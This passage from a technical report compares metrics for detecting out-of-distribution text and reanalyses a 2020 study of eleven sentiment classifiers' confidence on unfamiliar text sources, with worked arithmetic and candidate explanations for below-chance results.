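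Some papers report these metrics in another form or under another name. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports recall on OOD examples at a 5% false alarm rate, which is 100% minus FPR95_ID and has a chance level of 5%. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses FNR@95 for what this report calls FAR95, because it counts familiar examples as positive, which makes a false alarm a false negative.

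Swapping the positive and negative classes doesn't change AUROC if the signs of the scores are also flipped, but it does change AUPR. When Hendrycks and Gimpel withheld five newsgroups, AUPR was 45% with OOD posts as the positive class and 92% with familiar posts as the positive class. The chance levels were 16% and 84%, so the 92% is only eight points above chance.

### The case for each metric

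AUROC needs no threshold and has the same chance level on every test set, so it is the easiest of the three metrics to compare across tests. For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main metric and AUPR as a secondary check. But AUROC averages over every false alarm rate, including rates no operator would tolerate.

*GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* repeat a common argument for AUPR: when OOD examples are rare, AUROC is too optimistic and AUPR gives a more realistic picture. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that AUPR is the better metric for comparing models when one class is rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim's origin and found that authors often state it without a citation or credit it to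 papers that don't argue it. Their own analysis rewrites both metrics as averages over t, the score of a random positive example:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Apart from the fixed factor (1 − π), the difference is the denominator, the share of all texts the detector flags at t. This share is small at strict thresholds, so false alarms among the highest anomaly scores lower AUPR the most.

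In the nine-text example, a review is flagged just before a post twice. Swapping the review at 0.62 with the post at 0.70 corrects one pair, and so does swapping the review at 0.88 with the post at 0.93.

| | AUROC | AUPR | FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 80% | 77.1% | 40% |
| After swapping 0.62 and 0.70 | 85% | 85.4% | 40% |
| After swapping 0.88 and 0.93 | 85% | 80.4% | 20% |

Either repair raises AUROC by five points. AUPR rises more after the repair near the top of the list, and FAR95 changes only after the repair that involves the post with the highest confidence. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and that the rarity of positives is not enough to decide it. AUPR suits a reviewer who has time to read only the most suspicious texts. If a missed OOD text is far more harmful than a false alarm,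 they recommend giving priority to mistakes at low scores, which AUPR weights least.

They also warn that AUPR can favour whichever group of users has more positives. They simulated one group with 5% positives and another with 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, whereas choosing by AUPR improved it within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group.

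The argument for FAR95 is that many operators want to catch nearly all anomalies with few false alarms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich add that a strict threshold makes it easier to compare strong detectors, whose AUROCs may all be close to 100%. They used 95% recall for most of their image tests but 90% for text, so the chance level for their text results is 90%. FPR95_ID has the practical advantage that an operator can find its threshold using only familiar text.

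Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to all of these metrics for ignoring the distance between the two groups of scores. A detector can have a perfect AUROC with a gap so narrow that a slight error in the threshold ruins it. They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), which plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and averages the two areas. Lower is better. The area under the false alarm curve is just the average score of familiar texts, and the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the average score of OOD texts, so

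AUTC = ½ × [1 − (average OOD score − average in-distribution score)]

The concern about narrow gaps is reasonable, but AUTC is awkward for a sentiment classifier. With two labels, the score, 1 minus the confidence, never exceeds 0.5, so AUTC cannot fall below 0.25 even for a perfect detector. Doubling every score and the threshold would change the AUTC but none of the decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to rescaling. Their advice to report results at one fixed threshold for all the OOD test sets holds whether or not one uses AUTC.

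AUROC seems the best main metric for comparing text classifiers. Reporting FAR95 as well helps show whether a classifier is overconfident on a small share of out-of-distribution examples. AUPR is useful when the proportion of out-of-distribution examples in the test set is similar to that in deployment, which is seldom the case.

### Ties and sampling error

Confident classifiers produce tied confidence scores. With two labels, confidence depends only on d, the gap between the logits, and it rounds to exactly 1 once d passes about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic or about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic. Texts with gaps of 20 and 30 then get the same score, so confidence can't rank them. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) lists this saturation among the ways softmax confidence fails as a detector.

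Jaeger and colleagues measured how much rounding hurt error detection when they used an image Transformer's confidence to find its errors. AUROC was 85.9% in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding affected 82% of the test images, and 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax, or dividing them by a constant to shrink the gaps between them. With two labels, a researcher can also rank texts by d itself, which gives the same order without the rounding.

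The treatment of ties matters most when someone is checking for results below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues define AUROC with a strict inequality and no term for ties. If a classifier gave every text a confidence of 1, that formula, applied literally, would return 0%, the same result as for a perfectly reversed score. Counting each tie as half gives 50%, which is correct for a score with no information.

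Ties cause a separate problem for FAR95, because a threshold cannot separate tied texts. If 10% of OOD texts have a confidence of exactly 1, catching 95% means flagging every text in the test, so FAR95 is 100% whatever the true order was. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes the usual convention of drawing the ROC curve as a straight line across a tied group. Reading FAR95 off that line gives a lower figure, equivalent to flagging tied texts at random.

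AUROC is noisy on small test sets. For a useless score without ties, its standard error is √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)], where m and n are the numbers of OOD and in-distribution texts. With 100 OOD and 500 in-distribution texts, the standard error is 3.2 points, so an AUROC of 46% is compatible with a score that carries no information. With the four posts and five reviews in the example, it is 20 points, so the AUROC of 80% is very weak evidence that the score works. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is based on the same count of pairs, to confirm that their AUROCs differed from 50%.

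FAR95 can be much less stable than AUROC from sample to sample. A detector might give 95% of all possible OOD texts lower confidence than any familiar text, and the other 5% higher confidence than any familiar text. A random sample of 100 OOD texts then has a 62% chance of containing five or fewer of the overconfident ones, which makes FAR95 0%. Otherwise it is 100%. AUROC would typically move by only a couple of points between such samples.

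A bootstrap estimates this kind of error for any metric by drawing new test sets at random, with replacement, from the original one. *TriScore* (2026), which concerns images, did this 500 times and used the same resampled images for every method, which removed variation that affected all methods equally from the comparison. In the closest comparison, its score led a rival by 0.44 AUROC points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.82. The interval does not include variation from retraining the classifier, because only the test set was resampled.

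## The 2020 comparison of eleven text classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained eleven classifiers on SST-2 to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". They compared each classifier's confidence (the MSP) on the SST-2 test reviews with its confidence on texts from five other sources. The OOD texts came from the validation portions of these datasets:

- 20 Newsgroups
- Multi30K, a set of image descriptions in English and German, of which they used the English
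- RTE and SNLI, with the two sentences of each pair joined into one text
- WMT16, an English–German translation dataset, of which they used the English side

Neither label fits most of this text, so the experiment tests whether low confidence can identify text that clearly falls outside the task.

The seven older classifiers were a bag-of-words model and three encoders (averaging, LSTM and ConvNet), each tried once with word2vec vectors and once with GloVe vectors. The four pretrained Transformers were DistilBERT, BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa Large. The researchers tuned the word-vector classifiers for performance on held-out familiar data and fine-tuned the Transformers by BERT's standard procedure, with light adjustments. They used no OOD text in either step. The experiment therefore reasonably approximates the situation of a developer who builds a sentiment classifier without OOD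 detection in mind and later tries to use its confidence to flag unfamiliar text.

### Average results

The table gives each classifier's accuracy on SST-2 and its average detection results over the five OOD sources. All figures are percentages, and a lower FAR95 is better.

| Classifier | SST-2 accuracy | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| Average, word2vec | 81.4 | 86.2 | 51.8 |
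| Average, GloVe | 80.3 | 76.9 | 64.5 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 84.8 | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | not reported | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 43.0 | 88.7 |
| *Chance* | – | 95 | 50 |

Every Transformer has better averages than every older classifier, but the older classifiers also differ widely from one another. The gap in mean AUROC between the word2vec LSTM and the GloVe ConvNet is 23 points, larger than the 16-point gap between that ConvNet and RoBERTa.

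Only the word2vec LSTM has an average worse than chance. Its mean AUROC is 49.3%, which is so close to 50% that it amounts to no detection at all. No classifier has a mean FAR95 above the chance level of 95%. Results clearly worse than chance appear only in the separate scores for the five sources.

If a test set contains equal numbers of OOD texts from five sources, its AUROC is exactly the average of the five separate AUROCs, because a random OOD text is equally likely to come from each source. The bag-of-words classifier's mean AUROC of 54.2% is therefore what an operator would get if unfamiliar text arrived in equal parts from all five. The mean FAR95 need not equal the FAR95 for the mixture, because the mixture's threshold depends on the OOD texts the classifier is most confident about, and those may come mainly from one source.

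### Counting the results below chance

In the next table, each cell gives the AUROC first and the FAR95 second. Bold marks a result worse than chance.

| Classifier | 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | **17** / **100** | 77 / 61 | 63 / **100** | 56 / 81 | 58 / **100** |
| Average, word2vec | **19** / **100** | 75 / 57 | **47** / **100** | 58 / 83 | 60 / 91 |
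| Average, GloVe | **30** / **100** | 80 / 52 | 72 / 84 | 71 / 72 | 69 / 77 |
| LSTM, word2vec | **44** / 94 | 55 / 92 | **36** / 93 | 53 / 92 | 58 / 90 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 59 / 90 | 62 / 85 | 54 / 88 | 64 / 82 | 63 / 82 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 74 / 61 | 71 / 65 | 61 / 75 | 72 / 63 | 69 / 70 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 64 / 71 | 73 / 63 | 77 / 56 | 74 / 63 | 74 / 63 |
| BERT Large | 87 / 29 | 91 / 23 | 89 / 29 | 90 / 28 | 85 / 44 |
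| RoBERTa | 90 / 22 | 89 / 61 | 90 / 36 | 92 / 29 | 83 / 65 |

The seven older classifiers and five sources make 35 pairings. Eight of these are worse than chance on at least one metric, meaning an AUROC below 50% or a FAR95 above 95%. Four are worse than chance on both: 20 Newsgroups with the bag of words and with both averaging classifiers, and RTE with the word2vec average. Two others are worse than chance only on AUROC and two only on FAR95, which makes six for each metric.

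Four of the eight failures are on 20 Newsgroups, three are on RTE, and one is on WMT16. None is on Multi30K or SNLI. The two ConvNets and the GloVe LSTM never fall below chance on either metric.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe these results more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. In the abstract they write that many previous models are "frequently worse than chance". In the introduction they write "often near or worse than random chance", and where they discuss the results they write that FAR95 is "sometimes" worse than chance. The wording is the same in the second version of the preprint, from April 2020, and in the paper they published at the ACL conference that July.

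"Sometimes" is the most accurate word for how often the older classifiers did worse than chance, since six of the 35 pairings have an AUROC below 50%. "Frequently" is too strong overall, though it is fair for 20 Newsgroups, where four of the seven older classifiers are below 50%. The introduction's phrase is also accurate because it includes the word "near", and 15 of the 35 pairings have an AUROC of 60% or less. An operator would get little use from any of those 15.

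The bar chart in the paper's main text makes the older classifiers look worse than the full results do, because it shows the bag of words and the three word2vec classifiers but leaves out the three that used GloVe. Those four account for seven of the eight failed pairings. The eighth is the GloVe averaging classifier on 20 Newsgroups, the only failure among the 15 GloVe pairings. The researchers also write that the false alarm rates of models without pretraining are approximately 100% on 20 Newsgroups. That is true of the bag of words and the averaging classifiers and roughly true of the LSTMs (94% and 90%), but not of the ConvNets (61% and 71%).

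The claim that FAR95 is always better than chance is correct for the Transformers, by a wide margin. Across the 20 pairings of a Transformer with a source, AUROC ranges from 80% to 93% and FAR95 from 22% to 65%. On every source, the worst Transformer has a higher AUROC than the best older classifier.

RoBERTa has the best mean AUROC of the eleven models, but not the best FAR95. To catch 95% of the Multi30K captions, it has to flag 61% of film reviews. The word2vec average has to flag 57%, and the GloVe average only 52%, even though it mislabels almost one film review in five. On WMT16, the GloVe ConvNet has to flag 63% and RoBERTa 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues plot RoBERTa's confidences on film reviews and on WMT16 sentences, and they acknowledge that the two groups don't separate cleanly. An operator who insisted on catching 95% of unfamiliar texts would do better with either size of BERT.

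### Bag of words and the LSTM on RTE

Four pairings fail on one metric and pass on the other. On RTE, for example, the bag-of-words classifier has a FAR95 of 100% but an AUROC of 63%. As in the imaginary case of Detector A, though less extremely, the classifier is very confident on a minority of RTE texts, which is enough to make FAR95 very poor even though the overall ranking is still somewhat better than chance.

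The word2vec LSTM has the opposite problem on the same texts, with a FAR95 of 93% and an AUROC of 36%. It gives a random RTE text higher confidence than a random film review almost two times in three, which is clearly worse than chance. But the threshold that catches 95% of RTE texts wrongly flags 93% of film reviews, which is very slightly better than the 95% a random score would flag.

A little arithmetic shows how loosely the two metrics constrain each other. Write f for FAR95 as a fraction. On the ROC curve, recall is below 95% until the false alarm rate reaches f, and at least 95% from there on. The area under the curve must therefore satisfy

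0.95 × (1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − 0.05 × f

The LSTM's FAR95 of 93% is consistent with any AUROC from about 7% to 95%, and a FAR95 of 100% is consistent with any from 0% to 95%. A low FAR95 tells us much more about the AUROC. BERT Large's 29% on RTE guarantees an AUROC of at least 67%, and any FAR95 below 47% guarantees one above 50%, which rules out a reversed ranking.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that FAR95 is sometimes worse than chance because the models often assign higher probability to OOD examples than to familiar ones. The AUROCs are consistent with that explanation for the four pairings that are worse than chance on both metrics, but not for the bag of words on RTE and WMT16. Counting AUROCs below 50% is therefore a better way to find how often the older classifiers were more confident on unfamiliar text.

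Even that count of six may be slightly too high. The researchers do not give the sizes of their test sets, but with, say, 300 OOD texts and 1,800 film reviews, the AUROC of a score that carries no information would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The word2vec average's 47% on RTE could then easily be below 50% by chance. The figures of 17%, 19% and 30% on 20 Newsgroups are much too low to be explained by chance.

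### Reversing the score

The bag of words had an AUROC of only 17% on 20 Newsgroups, so reversing its score, to treat high confidence as a sign that a text is out-of-distribution, looks promising. If few texts have tied confidences, this would raise its AUROC there to 83%, about as good as BERT Base.

The reversal would also apply to every other kind of text. This table shows the AUROCs before and after the reversal for the classifier with the most extreme failure and the one with the lowest average.

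| Classifier and score | 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, as tested | 17 | 77 | 63 | 56 | 58 | 54.2 |
| Bag of words, reversed | 83 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 42 | 45.8 |
| LSTM with word2vec, as tested | 44 | 55 | 36 | 53 | 58 | 49.3 |
| LSTM with word2vec, reversed | 56 | 45 | 64 | 47 | 42 | 50.7 |

Reversing the scores would lower the bag-of-words model's result on Multi30K from 77% to 23% and put the model below chance on four sources where it had been above. The LSTM would be below chance on three sources instead of two, and its average would stay at chance.

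Whether reversing the score helps depends on the mix of unfamiliar text. If a share s of that text is newsgroup posts and the rest is captions, the bag-of-words AUROC is 17s + 77(1 − s), which equals 50 when s is 0.45. The reversed score is therefore better only when posts make up more than 45% of the unfamiliar text. An operator who doesn't know what users will send can't know which score is better.

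If the operator knew the source of each OOD test set, they could reverse the bag-of-words classifier's score for 20 Newsgroups and leave it alone for the other four. This would raise the classifier's average to 67.4%, but both ConvNets did better than that without this information.

### Accuracy does not predict detection

A developer choosing among the seven older classifiers would probably look first at their accuracy on film reviews, and so pick the word2vec LSTM. It has the highest accuracy of the seven, at 87.5%, but the worst detection averages of all eleven classifiers. The word2vec ConvNet is less accurate, at 85.3%, but its mean AUROC is 20 points higher and its mean FAR95 is 25 points lower.

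When the seven older classifiers are compared in pairs, the more accurate one has the higher mean AUROC in only eight of the 21 pairs. With each of the three encoders, word2vec gave higher accuracy than GloVe, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but a lower mean AUROC, by 3 to 13 points. These results show that a developer can't use a classifier's accuracy to judge how well it detects out-of-distribution text, though with so few classifiers they are not evidence that accuracy harms detection.

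Accuracy on unfamiliar film reviews is not a much better guide to detection. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the SST-2 classifiers on IMDB's longer amateur reviews. The GloVe LSTM was the most accurate of the seven older classifiers on IMDB, at 82.1%, but its mean AUROC of 60.4% is well below that of either ConvNet. The two ConvNets tied at 81.0% accuracy. In 12 of the other 20 pairs of older classifiers, the one with the higher IMDB accuracy is the better detector.

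The three Transformers with published SST-2 accuracies are more accurate and better at detection than all seven older classifiers. Across all ten models, accuracy and mean AUROC seem to rise together, but mostly because the models form two separate groups. The researchers point out that more accurate image classifiers are not reliably better detectors, so they did not expect the Transformers' high accuracy to improve detection. Among the Transformers, RoBERTa is two points more accurate than BERT Large and has nearly the same AUROC, but its mean FAR95 is 12.5 points worse.

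### One training task, one score and five sources

Every classifier in the experiment learned the same task, sorting film reviews into two classes, and the task itself probably made detection harder. In the earlier experiments on Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a GRU, a recurrent network closely related to the LSTM, separately on three tasks and used the MSP to detect text from ten other sources. Its mean AUROC was 61.6% when it was trained on film reviews, 82.7% when it was trained to sort posts into the 20 newsgroups, and 82.1% when it was trained to sort questions into 50 types. On the last two tasks, its AUROC was at least 75% for every source.

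A recurrent encoder without pretraining can thus detect unfamiliar text about as well as DistilBERT did in 2020, if it is trained on a task other than sentiment. The comparison is rough because the test texts differed, but it suggests that the 2020 LSTM results apply mainly to LSTMs trained on sentiment. The results for bags of words may not generalize either, since Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier used bags of words to classify Reuters news by subject and got AUROCs above 90% on the subjects they withheld.

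The GRU results also bear on how often film-review classifiers fall below chance. On none of its ten sources did the GRU trained on film reviews have an AUROC below 50%. Its lowest were 54.2% on Yelp and 54.3% on IMDB, where the sentiment labels still apply. On the two sources that were most nearly the same in both experiments, it did about as well as the LSTMs of 2020:

| Classifier trained on film reviews | AUROC, Multi30K | AUROC, WMT16 |
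|---|---|---|
| GRU, mean of 10 runs | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 55 | 58 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 62 | 63 |

The earlier experiments did not test this classifier on 20 Newsgroups or RTE, the sources of unfamiliar text on which the word2vec LSTM fell below chance. The closest source they used was a set of newsgroup texts from the English Web Treebank, a collection of several kinds of web writing. The GRU's AUROC on those texts was 63.8%, where chance is 50%. The experiments therefore don't independently confirm that recurrent sentiment classifiers do worse than chance on newsgroup posts, and they provide some evidence that this doesn't always happen.

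The GRU figures are averages of ten runs, but for the 2020 comparison Hendrycks and colleagues report one figure per pairing and mention neither repeated training runs nor error bars. Two networks trained on the same reviews from different random starting points can differ in their confidence on text that neither has seen. The size of the effect on the AUROCs is unknown. It is unlikely to explain a result of 17% or 19%, or the gap between the Transformers and the other models. It could well explain the word2vec LSTM's 44% on 20 Newsgroups, and small differences, such as the one in mean AUROC between BERT Large and RoBERTa, can't be interpreted without repeated runs.

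The researchers tried only one anomaly score, the MSP. They chose it because they considered it the state of the art for detectors with no sample outliers to learn from. The experiment therefore compares encoders by their classifiers' confidence. An encoder that did badly may still have kept information about the text that a different score could have used.

The five sources also cover only a narrow range of the texts that might cause problems. All of them were collected for purposes other than judging sentiment, which makes the Transformers look better at detection than they are. RoBERTa's AUROCs here range from 83% to 92%, far above the 57.5% that *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports for Yelp reviews.

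## Why some older classifiers were more confident on unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues report that several older classifiers were more confident on newsgroup posts than on film reviews, but they ran no experiment to find out why. The explanations below are based on how the classifiers are built and on results from other classifiers. An explanation is "demonstrated" if someone changed the supposed cause and saw the failure change with it, "supported" if existing results fit it, and "conjectured" if it could produce the failure but nobody has checked. No explanation of the 2020 results has been demonstrated.

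Softmax would explain high confidence on all text, but not why the classifiers were more confident on posts than on reviews. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that softmax is a smooth approximation of a function that picks only the highest-scoring class, so it rarely gives evenly spread probabilities, even for nonsense. But it treats a given gap between two logits the same way whatever text produced it, so something earlier in the classifier must have made the gap larger for the posts.

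### Two settings the paper leaves out

Whether a longer text produces a larger gap depends on whether the classifier divides its word counts by the length of the text. How the classifier handles words it has never seen also matters. The paper specifies neither, but it does say that the team built its word-vector models in AllenNLP, a software library for language research. The library's defaults are a reasonable guide to what the team may have done.

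AllenNLP's bag-of-words component, *bag_of_word_counts_token_embedder*, uses raw counts without dividing them by the length of the text. It keeps a marker for unknown words unless the user chooses to ignore them. The library's encoder for combining word vectors adds them together, and divides the sum by the number of words only if the user turns on the "averaged" option.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe this second type of classifier as using "word averages", so they presumably switched the option on. If they forgot, their averaging classifiers were summing. This is worth checking because the AUROCs of the bag of words and the word2vec average are within two points of each other on every source except RTE, four of the five (17% and 19% on 20 Newsgroups, for example). That is odd if one classifier summed and the other averaged, since the two operations respond to length in opposite ways.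 The two classifiers could also share some other cause of failure. Readers can confirm both settings in the team's code, which the paper links to.

### Summed weights make long texts look certain

Suppose the bag-of-words classifier uses raw counts and a single linear layer. Each occurrence of a word then adds a fixed weight to d, the "positive" logit minus the "negative" one. "Superb" might add 2, "dull" might subtract 2, and "gearbox" might add 0.3 for no good reason. Leaving out a constant, a text of n words has

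d = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n

In a text that expresses no opinion, the weights are more or less accidental, so we can treat them as independent draws with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Positive and negative weights tend to partly cancel. The variance of the sum is 0.25n, so its standard deviation is 0.5√n. If the sum is roughly normal, the average absolute value of d is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or about 0.4√n.

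A 19-word text therefore has a typical gap of 1.74, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.74)) gives a confidence of 0.85. A 300-word text has a typical gap of 6.9 and a confidence of 0.999. The longer text contains no more praise or complaint than the shorter one, but its gap has more chances to drift away from zero because it has more words.

The same assumptions predict an AUROC. If familiar and unfamiliar texts both have random weights of the same size, the ratio of their gaps follows a Cauchy distribution, and

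AUROC = (2/π) × arctan √(n_in / n_out)

where n_in and n_out are the lengths of the familiar and unfamiliar texts. The standard deviation of the weights cancels out, so the prediction doesn't depend on having guessed 0.5 correctly. With 19-word reviews and 300-word posts, the formula gives 16%. The bag of words scored 17% on 20 Newsgroups.

The close match is partly luck. The weights of words in film reviews aren't random, because the classifier learned from film reviews and labels 80.6% of them correctly. Shifting the reviews' gaps away from zero by enough to produce that accuracy raises the predicted AUROC to about 21%. If words in newsgroup posts had weights half as large as those in reviews, which is plausible for posts about disk drives and gaskets, the simple formula would give 30% instead of 16%. Accounting for repeated words would lower the prediction. A word that occurs ten times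 adds its weight ten times, so the draws aren't independent and long posts tend to have larger gaps than the formula allows. The prediction stays well below 50% with these corrections, and that result is more reliable than the close match.

The sums may also explain some of the FAR95 values of 100%. Under the same assumptions, about 13% of 500-word texts would have a gap above 17, which is large enough that 32-bit arithmetic would round their confidences to exactly 1, leaving them tied.

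Length explains the results on other sources less well. RTE pairs are generally longer than SNLI pairs, so a length effect should make them harder to detect, but the bag of words had a higher AUROC on RTE (63% against 56%). Length also doesn't easily explain its 77% on Multi30K's short captions. After adjusting for the classifier's accuracy, the model predicts about 60% for texts as long as the reviews. The words in captions may have smaller weights, as well as being fewer, since "a man on a ladder" contains nothing that resembles an opinion.

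The effect of length on a sum is mathematically certain. If the researchers used raw counts, the evidence supports this effect as an explanation of the bag-of-words result on newsgroup posts.

### Averaging reverses the effect

If an averaging classifier has a linear head, the gap is the average of the individual scores of the text's n words. If those scores are random with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which shrinks as the text gets longer.

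In the table, the averaging classifier's weights are 19 times as large as the summing classifier's, so that both have the same typical confidence on a 19-word text.

| Words of random weight | Typical confidence, summed | Typical confidence, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.61 |

Long, irrelevant posts should therefore be easy for an averaging classifier to detect. Averaging inverts the ratio of lengths in the AUROC formula, so the predicted AUROC for 300-word posts becomes 84%. The two averaging classifiers in the 2020 comparison scored 19% and 30%. If they really averaged, random variation can't explain these low scores.

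The calculation assumed that the scores have a mean of zero. Averaging removes variation around the mean but does not change the mean itself. Suppose the words in newsgroup posts favor one label slightly on average, perhaps because technical words have vectors near those of words that critics use in complaints. In a short post, variation among the words may hide this bias, but in a 300-word post nearly all of that variation cancels out and the bias remains.

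The average word score doesn't have to be far from zero to make the classifier more confident on posts than on film reviews. Suppose the average in posts is 3 instead of 0, about a third of the standard deviation of a single word's score in this example. Almost every 300-word post then has a gap close to 3 and a confidence close to 0.95. The gaps for film reviews still vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2.2, and fewer than one in five reviews has a larger gap than a typical post. The AUROC is about 18%.

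One possible cause of such a lean is that AllenNLP adjusts pretrained word vectors during training unless the user freezes them. Training then fits the vectors of words in the film reviews to the sentiment task but leaves all other vectors unchanged. Nothing in training ensures that the unchanged vectors average out to a neutral score. The paper doesn't say whether the team froze the vectors.

This explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, the classifier should give almost all the newsgroup posts the same label, which is easy to check. Random drift in a sum would instead lead it to label about half of them "positive" and the rest "negative".

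### Words that vanish from the input

The film reviews used to train a classifier probably don't contain the word "carburettor". If the software drops unknown words before classification, the classifier receives only the words in a post that also appear in those reviews. This removes the most distinctive evidence that the post is unfamiliar.

When a classifier averages word scores, dropping unknown words can directly raise its confidence. If a ten-word text has two words that score 4 and eight that score zero, the average is 0.8, which gives a confidence of 0.69. If six of the zero-scoring words are unknown and the software drops them before dividing, the average becomes 2 and the confidence 0.88. If the software replaces them with zero vectors and counts them in the length, the confidence stays at 0.69. Two programs that both "ignore" unknown words can therefore give different detection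 results.

Keeping a shared marker for unknown words creates another risk, because every unknown word then has the same weight and the weights can't cancel. If the marker's weight is 0.1, sixty unknown words add 6 to a summed gap, which is enough on its own to give a confidence of 0.998. If the vocabulary includes every word in the training reviews, the marker never appears during training, so its weight stays close to its random starting value. That value could be too small to matter or large enough to decide the label of every technical post.

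The averaging classifier had a higher AUROC with GloVe than with word2vec on all five sources, possibly because GloVe has vectors for more of the words in those sources. The two sets of vectors also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that unknown words made the classifier more confident on unfamiliar text.

### Two labels leave most differences unmeasured

Before softmax, the last layer of a two-label classifier reduces the text's vector h to a single number:

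d = (u_positive − u_negative) · h + c

Here u_positive and u_negative are the learned weights for the labels, and c is a constant. If h has 300 dimensions, the gap depends on only one direction in that space and not on the other 299. A post about motorcycles may be far from every film review in a direction that separates vehicles from films, but moving in that direction doesn't change the gap. The gap changes only with what the post has in common with praise or complaint.

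A classifier with K labels has K − 1 independent gaps between logits, so one with 50 labels can respond to as many as 49 directions. Random logits are also less likely to favor one label clearly when there are 50. If they are large enough to give a typical confidence of 0.85 with two labels, logits of the same size give only about 0.2 with 50. Both classifiers learn to be confident on their own training material, so confidence can differ much more between familiar and unfamiliar text in the 50-label classifier.

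Results from the GRUs that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained on three tasks are consistent with this. The table shows the GRUs' AUROCs on four of the ten unfamiliar sources, before they were exposed to any sample outliers.

| Training texts | Labels | SNLI | Multi30K | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 2 | 75.7 | 58.5 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Questions (TREC) | 50 | 94.0 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
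| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 87.7 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 78.7 |

The two-label classifier is the worst in every column. Its scores on the full set of ten sources suggest that it is more confident when the language is opinionated. Its three lowest AUROCs are on Yelp, IMDB and the reviews section of the English Web Treebank (58.1%), the only sources made up of reviews. Its AUROC on emails from the same treebank is 68.5%.

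The tasks also differ in what the classifier learns. Sorting questions or newsgroup posts means learning about subject matter, which also distinguishes most of the test sources, whereas sorting reviews means learning about opinion. The table can't separate the effect of this difference from that of the number of labels. Having only two labels can't be enough to cause a failure, because the 2020 Transformers had the same two and did well. The evidence supports the explanation as a reason why detection is hard for sentiment classifiers, but the explanation doesn't account for AUROCs as low as 17%. A classifier whose confidence was unrelated to whether text was familiar would score near 50%, so a score far below that requires some systematic effect.

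### Confidence far from the training data

Some classifiers become more confident as an input moves away from their training data. In a linear classifier, the gap between two class scores is w · h + c, where h is the input vector and w and c are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. Multiplying h by a growing number α changes the gap to α(w · h) + c, whose size grows without limit unless w · h is zero.

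Networks with ReLU units behave in much the same way. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so the network computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces joined at the edges. A straight line leading outward eventually enters its last piece and stays there, and from then on the gap changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, confidence approaches 1.

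This matters for text only if unfamiliar texts have vectors that are far out, which depends on the encoder. Suppose someone copies a text ten times and submits the copies as one document. In a bag of words with raw counts, every count becomes ten times as large. If the original gap was 1.5 and there is no constant term, the new gap is 15, and the confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.9999997 although the content is the same. If the encoder averages the word vectors instead, the document's vector is the same as the original text's, so the confidence doesn't change. An average is never longer than the longest word vector in it, and for a long text it is usually close to the middle of the space.

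The other encoders lie between these extremes. The ConvNet encoder in AllenNLP keeps only the largest response of each filter, so repeating a text adds nothing new except where one copy meets the next. A text with 300 different words has more chances to produce a large response, but the effect is mild. The largest of 19 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.8 and the largest of 300 about 2.9, while a sum of random weights grows fourfold over the same range. A long text is also likely to activate both filters that detect praise and filters that detect complaints, and their effects partly cancel. The entries of an LSTM's final output stay between −1 and 1 however long the text is, which limits the size of the logits.

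These differences roughly match the order of the 2020 results on newsgroup posts, where the bag of words did worst and neither ConvNet fell below chance. The averaging classifiers don't fit, unless they were actually summing. For the bag of words, "far from the data" and "long" mean almost the same thing, so this explanation adds little to the one about sums. For the averaging classifiers, the explanation is a conjecture and not very likely.

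### Where length fails as an explanation

Newsgroup posts caused the worst failures, and they are much longer than SST-2 reviews. But length doesn't explain all the results, because some earlier ones don't follow this pattern.

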